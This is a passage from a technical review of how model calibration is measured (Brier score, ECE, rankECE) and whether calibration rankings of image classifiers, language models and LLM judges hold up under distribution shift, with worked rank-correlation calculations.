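Adjusting the scores for classification error, as Minderer and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem, because models with the same accuracy can still differ in refinement. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated and right 80% of the time. One has a confidence of 0.8 in every answer, so its score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The other has a confidence of 1 in half its answers and 0.6 in the rest, so its score is (0 + 0.24)/2 = 0.12. Adjusting for accuracy doesn't reduce this difference of 0.04, even though neither model has any calibration error.

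The problem goes away when the network stays the same and only the correction changes. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, use this to compare dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tables of data and images. They rank each method by how much it improves the Brier score:

$$\text{improvement} = \text{Brier score before correction} - \text{Brier score after correction}$$

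A correction that uses only the network's probabilities can't add information about the right answer, so it can't lower the refinement error. Any improvement in the score must come from better calibration. A correction can raise the refinement error, though, which worsens the score. For example, replacing every prediction with the overall class frequencies would give a low ECE but a poor Brier score.

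The choice of measure changed the results. Methods that sort predictions into bins and give each bin a single probability did well by ECE with 15 bins, but many of them did worse by Brier score than smoother methods, and some did worse than no correction. Berta and colleagues therefore report ECE only as a diagnostic, not to rank methods. They prefer the Brier score to log-likelihood, which gives an infinite penalty if a model assigns the correct answer a probability of zero.

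CalArena doesn't test distribution shift, but the argument also applies under shift. On a given set of shifted images, a network has the same refinement error before and after temperature scaling, so a change in its Brier score reflects only calibration. The argument doesn't extend to comparing an ensemble with a single network, or the hospital's five classifiers with each other, because their refinement errors differ. The Brier score also covers every class's probability, and Berta and colleagues warn that rankings could differ for top-label calibration, which most studies of shift measure.

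### rankECE

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, propose a measure called rankECE that needs neither bins nor any other setting. It applies to predictions of an outcome that either happens (*Y* = 1) or doesn't (*Y* = 0). There are three steps:

1. Sort the cases by predicted probability *Z*.
2. For each case, calculate the residual *Y* − *Z*.
3. Multiply each residual by the next one in the sorted list, add up the products and divide by the number of cases *n*.

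$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(Y_i - Z_i)(Y_{i+1} - Z_{i+1})$$

Neighbours in the list have almost the same predicted probability but separate outcomes. Suppose a model predicts 0.8 for two patients and the true probability of illness is 0.6. The residual is 0.2 for a patient who is ill and −0.8 for one who isn't. Both are ill with a probability of 0.36, only one is with a probability of 0.48, and neither is with a probability of 0.16. The expected product is

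$$0.36 \times 0.04 - 0.48 \times 0.16 + 0.16 \times 0.64 = 0.04$$

The expected product is 0.04, the square of the true miscalibration of 0.2. If the true probability were 0.8, the expected product would be 0. Squaring a single residual would give 0.28 on average in the first case and 0.16 in the second, mostly because of chance in the outcomes.

Chatterjee and Barber prove that the expected value of rankECE is between zero and the true squared calibration error. It falls short of the true value by at most (*V* + 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases and *V* is the total amount by which miscalibration rises and falls as the predicted probability goes from 0 to 1. With *V* = 1 and 1,000 cases, the shortfall is at most 0.002. Some condition, such as a limit on *V*, is unavoidable because no method can estimate calibration error accurately for every possible model, however many cases there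 are.

They also prove, without assumptions about the model, that the measured value is close to its expected value. With 95% probability, the difference is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{81 \ln 40}{32\,n}}$$

This is about 0.10 for 1,000 cases, which is far too loose for ranking models, since a constant miscalibration of 0.05 has a square of only 0.0025. The typical error is much smaller. For a well-calibrated model with confidences near 0.85, their large-sample result gives a standard error of about 0.004. But two classifiers miscalibrated by 0.02 and 0.03 would have expected values of about 0.0004 and 0.0009, so 1,000 scans couldn't separate them, even with most of the bias removed.

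Chatterjee and Barber tested rankECE on four language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative. They used 50,000 Amazon reviews to estimate each model's true calibration error as a reference value, then drew samples of 100 to 10,000. The rankECE estimates were closer to the reference value than binned estimates were. Ten bins worked well for two models but not for the other two. They did not test whether rankECE ranks models more reliably or how it behaves under shift.

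Although rankECE is restricted to binary outcomes, it can in principle still be used for most of the rankings in this debate. Roelofs and colleagues treat top-label calibration as a binary problem in which the outcome is whether the model's answer is right, and rankECE could be applied to image classifiers in the same way. It can't measure whether the probabilities of all the classes are right, because there is no single order in which to sort lists of probabilities. Chatterjee and Barber leave that problem open.

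### What a test of rank transfer should report

A study of rank transfer should give an interval for each model's clean and shifted ECE, along with the number of test images. It should also report how repeatable the clean ranking is. Researchers can measure this by splitting the clean images at random into two halves, ranking the models on each half, and calculating tau between the two rankings. If that tau is only 0.5, a tau of 0.4 between clean and shifted data is little evidence that the shift reordered the models. ECE estimates from half the images are noisier, so this check somewhat understates how well rankings from two full-sized test sets could agree.

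The study should also use more than one measure. Equal-mass ECE before and after temperature scaling would show whether average overconfidence drives the result. The signed gap has no bins or absolute values, so it avoids both biases of ECE, although opposite errors can cancel. The number of images and bins should be the same for clean and shifted data, since otherwise the upward bias will differ. Minderer and colleagues published their measurements in 28 variants, and comparing these would show how much tau depends on the measure.

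Finally, tau needs a confidence interval. Lehmann and colleagues calculated one by repeatedly resampling their encoders. This shows how much tau depends on which encoders are in the set, but not how much measurement noise has lowered it. Resampling the test images as well, with the same images for every model, would help to show that. Including more models would also make tau more precise. For unrelated rankings of 100 models, 95% of tau values fall between about −0.13 and 0.13, a range roughly a third as wide as for 16 models.

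## Whether the image results hold for language models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. A hospital might also want a language model to sort referral letters by urgency, and it would again have calibration figures only for texts from elsewhere. It's harder to test whether those figures rank language models correctly for the hospital's letters, because it is often unclear which texts count as in-distribution for a language model.

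A fine-tuned text classifier is trained on labelled examples of one task, so held-out examples from the same source are in-distribution. In-distribution data is harder to identify for a general language model, because it answers from instructions alone and its developer rarely publishes the training data. Studies of such models therefore compare calibration on one benchmark with calibration on another, but a benchmark may resemble the training data of some models and not others.

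### Reading a confidence from a language model

Researchers get a confidence from a general language model in two main ways. They can give the model a list of options, take the probability it assigns to each option's label as the next token, and rescale these probabilities to sum to 1. They can also ask the model to state a probability in its reply.

The choice between stated probabilities and answer probabilities can change which model looks better calibrated. Rafe and Das (2026) used both methods on several models in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. On questions about simulated office work, Gemma-4-31B had a lower ECE than Qwen3.6-27B when measured from stated probabilities (0.106 vs. 0.126), but a higher one when measured from answer probabilities (0.244 vs. 0.061). Gemma chose nearly the same answers both times.

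Stated probabilities also depend on the model following the required format. When a reply was unreadable, Rafe and Das assigned every option the same probability. In a test with six emotions, 77% of Mistral-Small-24B's replies were unreadable, so most of its confidence scores were one in six. Its ECE was 0.071, the lowest of the eight sets of results from general language models, but its accuracy was 24%.

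### Fine-tuned encoders

The clearest text counterpart to the image studies is from 2020. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned two pretrained encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, which turn a text into numbers that a classifier can use. They also trained two much smaller networks, DA and ESIM, that had no such pretraining. Each model learned three tasks and then took a test from the same source and one from a different source:

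- The first task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The familiar data were SNLI, and the shifted data were MNLI, which covers other kinds of writing.
- The second was to recognise paraphrases, with questions from the site Quora (QQP) as familiar data and Twitter posts (TwitterPPDB) as shifted data.
- The third was to choose the most plausible continuation of a text. The familiar data were SWAG, and the shifted data were HellaSWAG, a harder set designed to mislead pretrained models.

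The table gives ECE before any temperature scaling, averaged over five training runs:

| Model | SNLI | MNLI (shifted) | QQP | TwitterPPDB (shifted) | SWAG | HellaSWAG (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.034 | 0.098 | 0.060 | 0.404 |
| ESIM | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.070 | 0.196 |
| BERT | 0.025 | 0.070 | 0.027 | 0.085 | 0.025 | 0.126 |
| RoBERTa | 0.019 | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.096 | 0.018 | 0.119 |

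The two small networks, DA and ESIM, are the best calibrated on SNLI and the worst on MNLI. Only two of the six pairs of models keep their order (DA and ESIM, and BERT and RoBERTa), so tau is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. Tau is also −0.33 for the paraphrase task, but 0.67 for the third task, where only DA and ESIM change places. Across the three tasks, nine of the 18 pairs keep their order, as many as expected by chance.

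In-distribution accuracy better predicted how the models ranked on calibration under shift. RoBERTa was the most accurate model on all three in-distribution test sets, followed by BERT, ESIM and DA. Ranking the models by shifted ECE gives the same order for 14 of the 18 pairs. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits the image evidence that calibration rankings can reflect differences in accuracy.

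BERT and RoBERTa have the same basic architecture and 110 million parameters each, and differ mainly in their pretraining. RoBERTa was better calibrated on all three in-distribution sets and on two of the three shifted ones. Temperature scaling didn't change which model was better calibrated on any of the six sets.

Desai and Durrett also trained both encoders with label smoothing, using a target of 0.9 for the correct class. Each encoder therefore has four versions, with and without smoothing and with and without temperature scaling. On familiar data, these versions ranked in the same order for both encoders on all three tasks. From best to worst calibrated, they were scaled without smoothing, unscaled without smoothing, unscaled with smoothing, and scaled with smoothing.

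Under shift, that order sometimes held and sometimes reversed:

| Shifted data | Tau for the four versions of BERT | Tau for the four versions of RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| TwitterPPDB | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| HellaSWAG | −1.00 | −0.33 |

Label smoothing showed the same trade-off in RoBERTa as in image models. Without temperature scaling, it raised RoBERTa's ECE on SWAG from 0.018 to 0.088 but lowered it on HellaSWAG from 0.119 to 0.021.

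BERT's best temperature was 0.99 on the familiar data, SWAG, which means almost no correction, but 3.61 on HellaSWAG. Scaling with the temperature fitted on SWAG therefore left BERT's ECE on HellaSWAG almost unchanged, at 0.128.

Because the two encoders are the same size, the study can't show whether larger encoders keep their calibration better, as larger image models did within most families. *On the effects of transformer size on in- and out-of-domain calibration* (Dan and Roth, 2021) examined that question. On in-distribution data, size seems to matter little. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn--ABERS Predictors* (2022) compared two larger and two smaller encoders on four tasks and found no dramatic difference in ECE, though the larger ones did better on two of the tasks.

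### Twelve ways to fine-tune one model

A more recent test uses Llama3-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues, who developed the EUA-Cal training method, fine-tuned it in 12 ways on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. They then tested the resulting models on harder science questions (ARC-Challenge), other science questions (SciQ) and everyday knowledge questions (CommonsenseQA). They didn't calculate rank correlations, but readers can do so from their ECE tables.

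Twelve methods make 66 pairs. Between ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, 58 pairs keep their order and eight switch:

$$\tau = \frac{58 - 8}{66} = 0.76$$

The table gives the same calculation for all three shifted sets, along with the values for ECE with equal-mass bins:

| Compared with ARC-Easy | Tau, standard ECE | Tau, equal-mass ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| SciQ | 0.79 | 0.52 |
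| CommonsenseQA | 0.76 | 0.42 |

By standard ECE, the clean ranking is a good guide to the ranking under shift. Leaving out EUA-Cal, which its developers had most reason to tune well, lowers tau only slightly, to between 0.71 and 0.78. That is close to the 0.81 for seven calibration methods on one image network in tests by Chakraborty and colleagues. Clean ECE was well spread out in both cases, ranging from 0.017 to 0.076 here.

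Two related methods, EDL and IB-EDL, account for much of the lower agreement with equal-mass bins. Both train the model to limit how much evidence it assigns to an answer. On ARC-Easy, EDL ranks third and IB-EDL second by standard ECE, but they rank sixth and eighth by equal-mass ECE. On the shifted sets, both are always in the top three by either measure. A developer who chose methods by equal-mass ECE on ARC-Easy would have missed two of the best methods for shifted data, even though equal-mass bins are generally less biased.

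Label smoothing did not repeat its success with RoBERTa. It ranked fifth on ARC-Easy but ninth on ARC-Challenge, where its ECE was 0.187, slightly higher than the 0.183 of ordinary fine-tuning. Whether a technique rises or falls in the ranking can therefore differ between studies.

These shifts are also fairly mild. All four benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, and three are about science. Accuracy on SciQ was about 92%, almost the same as on ARC-Easy, so SciQ hardly tests the effect of a fall in accuracy. ARC-Challenge is harder, but with ordinary fine-tuning, its difficulty seems to matter more than the change of training set. The model's ECE on ARC-Challenge was 0.172 after fine-tuning on that set and 0.183 after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy. The change of training set mattered more for the better methods. For EUA-Cal, the corresponding figures were 0.036 and 0.093.

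### Ten models on eight benchmarks

Choosing between different language models is closer to the hospital's problem. Rafe and Das, university researchers who did not develop the models, published ECE for a varied set of models on eight benchmarks. The set includes general language models and decision models, a newer type that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing a reply.

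The calculations below use ten models. They include one set of results per model, from answer probabilities where there was a choice, because several models often broke the format for stated ones. They leave out two decision models, both called Laya, whose input limit was too short for long lists of options. Five of the benchmarks are:

- Typed-decisions contains questions about simulated office work, such as whether to pay an invoice. The reference answers come from another language model.
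- CLINC-150 asks which of 150 purposes a request to a virtual assistant has.
- Banking77 asks the same kind of question about bank customers' queries, with 77 purposes.
- The emotion benchmark asks which of six emotions a social media post expresses, with labels taken from the hashtags.
- GoEmotions asks the same question about comments on the site Reddit, with labels that human raters agreed on.

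| Model | Typed-decisions | CLINC-150 | Banking77 | Emotion | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.314 | 0.203 |
| Kev-0.8B | 0.060 | 0.254 | 0.149 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Kev-9B | 0.087 | 0.377 | 0.243 | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| decider-2b | 0.094 | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.072 |
| this-that-model-1.0 | 0.196 | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.111 | 0.185 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.057 | 0.069 | 0.067 | 0.287 | 0.173 |
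| Qwen3-14B | 0.117 | 0.204 | 0.237 | 0.136 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.061 | 0.044 | 0.101 | 0.371 | 0.225 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.244 | 0.058 | 0.176 | 0.517 | 0.416 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.112 | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.370 | 0.210 |

The first six are decision models, and the rest are general language models. All the figures are for the models as released.

Ten models make 45 pairs. Between the two emotion benchmarks, only three pairs switch: Kev-0.8B overtakes Kev-9B, and both Qwen3-14B and Nimble-9B overtake this-that-model-1.0. Decider-2b and Kev-0.8B are tied on GoEmotions, so that pair counts as neither concordant nor discordant:

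$$\tau = \frac{41 - 3}{45} = 0.84$$

The same calculation for every pair of these benchmarks gives:

| Tau | CLINC-150 | Banking77 | Emotion | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed-decisions | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| CLINC-150 | – | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Banking77 | – | – | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Emotion | – | – | – | 0.84 |

In 95% of cases, two unrelated rankings of ten models have a tau between about −0.49 and 0.49. The calibration ranking clearly carries over from one emotion benchmark to the other, and probably carries over somewhat between the two benchmarks on the purpose of a request. It hardly carries over between different kinds of task. For example, Jev is the best-calibrated model on CLINC-150 but ranks seventh on the emotion benchmark.

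The other three benchmarks involve predicting whether an online conversation will turn into a personal attack, whether a participant in a conversation holds a position of power, and how polite a request is. Across all 28 pairs of benchmarks, tau averages 0.12 and is lowest between CLINC-150 and the personal-attack benchmark (−0.58). But the rankings for power and emotion agree quite well (0.60), even though the tasks are very different. Most of the ten models are often wrong on both, so the least confident models tend to rank best. Similar difficulty may therefore affect agreement as much as similar subject matter does.

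The two Kev models show how one setting can reverse a ranking. Their developer fixed their temperatures at about 2.3, which lowers their confidence. The Kev models rank near the top on the emotion benchmarks, where other models are badly overconfident. On CLINC-150, Kev-9B is right 85% of the time, so overconfidence alone could give it an ECE of at most 0.15. Its ECE of 0.377 must come mainly from underconfidence. At a temperature of 1, its ECE would be 0.051. Rafe and Das conclude that a temperature fitted on questions with few options doesn't transfer to questions with 150.

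Without the two Kev models, tau between CLINC-150 and Banking77 falls from 0.49 to 0.32, so some of the agreement between these two benchmarks about the purpose of requests comes from one unsuitable setting. Tau between the two emotion benchmarks rises slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86. Seven of the ten models have an ECE between 0.032 and 0.069 on CLINC-150, and with 600 test questions, sampling noise could determine the order of many pairs of these models. Sampling noise can't explain the disagreements involving the emotion benchmark, where ECE ranges from 0.043 to 0.517.

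These benchmarks also show that familiar data is hard to define. The training data for decider-2b, on which this-that-model-1.0 is based, included the training sets of CLINC-150 and the emotion benchmark. The Kev models' training data included Banking77. Moving from the emotion benchmark to GoEmotions is therefore a shift for decider-2b, whose accuracy falls from 80% to 62% and whose ECE rises from 0.043 to 0.072. Jev's ECE falls from 0.314 to 0.203 over the same move. A ranking on the emotion benchmark mixes models trained on that benchmark's training set with models that probably weren't.

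Temperature scaling may improve the agreement. Rafe and Das also fitted a separate temperature for each model and task, using labelled examples kept apart from the test questions. The three taus among typed-decisions, CLINC-150 and the emotion benchmark then rise from 0.13, 0.02 and −0.27 to 0.33, 0.33 and 0.29, as one would expect from the image studies. However, the new values are still within the range expected by chance, and image researchers normally fit the temperature only on clean data, not separately for each task. A hospital with enough labelled letters to fit every model's temperature could also use them to rank the models.

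A much larger test is already possible with the Decision Index, a community leaderboard that Rafe and Das describe. It reports calibration error for the hosted model Jev and 70 open decision models on 38 benchmarks. That would give 703 pairs of benchmarks to compare, with seven times as many models, although many of the 70 are reproductions of Jev and so aren't independent.

### Miscalibration that follows the task

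The low taus between different tasks would make sense if a model's over- or underconfidence depended heavily on the task. *Zuse* (Imam, 2026) provides evidence of this from three decision models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. However, Imam founded the company that makes the models, and he used the main test set to choose between versions.

That test set covers 27 European languages and 11 sources that were not in the training data. The largest model's signed gap ranged from −0.071 to +0.091 across sources. All three models were overconfident on general knowledge questions and underconfident when judging whether a sentence was grammatical. Language made no detectable difference, since the signed gap on the same reading and topic questions in 26 languages varied by about as much as sampling noise would produce.

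Pooling the sources hid much of the miscalibration, because overconfidence on some sources cancelled underconfidence on others. The largest model had an ECE of 0.016 on the pooled data, but 0.035 when Imam calculated ECE for each source and averaged the results, weighted by source size. The best temperature for a single source ranged from about 0.25 to 2.5, and the one temperature Imam fitted for all 11 sources reduced ECE on only seven of them.

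A change that moves every language model's signed gap by the same amount can reverse the models' ranking by ECE, as it can for image models that start out underconfident. A new task can move the gap in either direction, so a buyer would need each model's signed gap on a similar task to predict the ranking.

The order of the three sizes seems more stable. On the pooled European data, ECE was 0.016 for the largest model, 0.023 for the middle one and 0.032 for the smallest. Imam also tested the larger two on a task new to them, choosing when a program should use a tool. The largest had a mean confidence of 73% and an accuracy of 57%, and the middle one had 68% and 40%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy were about +0.15 and +0.28, so the larger model was again better calibrated. It was also more accurate on both tests, which may explain its better calibration. In the image families, by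 contrast, the larger models were usually slightly worse calibrated on clean data.

### Whether a correction carries over to a new task

Developers also use language models as judges to estimate the probability that another model's answer is correct. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction fitted on one kind of task improves a judge's confidence on another. They used 13 judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarising, with 40 answers per task.

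Their main results cover eight judges and 448 moves from one task to another. They measured the change in Brier score and how often a correction made it worse:

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Share of moves made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature fitted on one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature fitted on all the other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling fitted on one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
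| Temperature fitted on 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Platt scaling is like temperature scaling but also adds a constant, so it can fit the base rate of correct answers on the old task. That may be why it transfers less well. The differences between the three temperature methods are small compared with their margins of error. Each test used only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single move.

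Temperature scaling did well on average partly because the judges' original confidences were poor. For four judges that were more capable and had better original confidences, Platt scaling fitted on another task made the Brier score worse in 55% of moves between tasks. Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the new task still helped.

Afrin and Shihab also tested whether developers could use the change in accuracy between tasks to predict that a correction would fail. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 when the judges rated answers from a second model. The judge's original Brier score on a few labelled answers from the new task was a more consistent predictor.

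They give an example of why a change in accuracy isn't enough to determine the change in calibration error. Suppose a judge gives half of all answers a 0.25 probability of being correct and the other half 0.75, and on the old task these answers are right 25% and 75% of the time. On one new task these rates stay the same, and on another they swap, so the answers rated 0.25 are right 75% of the time and those rated 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on all three tasks, but the judge's calibration error is 0 on the first new task and 0.5 on the second.

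More unlabelled data can't solve this in general. Suppose every answer on a new task looks the same to the judge, and the true chance that an answer is correct could be either 0.25 or 0.75. Any method without labels has to return the same probability in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. Distinguishing the two cases requires labels or an assumption about how the tasks are related.

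Sixteen labels are far too few to rank several models, though they may be enough to correct one. If a model is right 80% of the time, its accuracy measured on 16 referral letters has a standard error of 0.10, which is larger than most of the ECE differences the hospital would be trying to detect.
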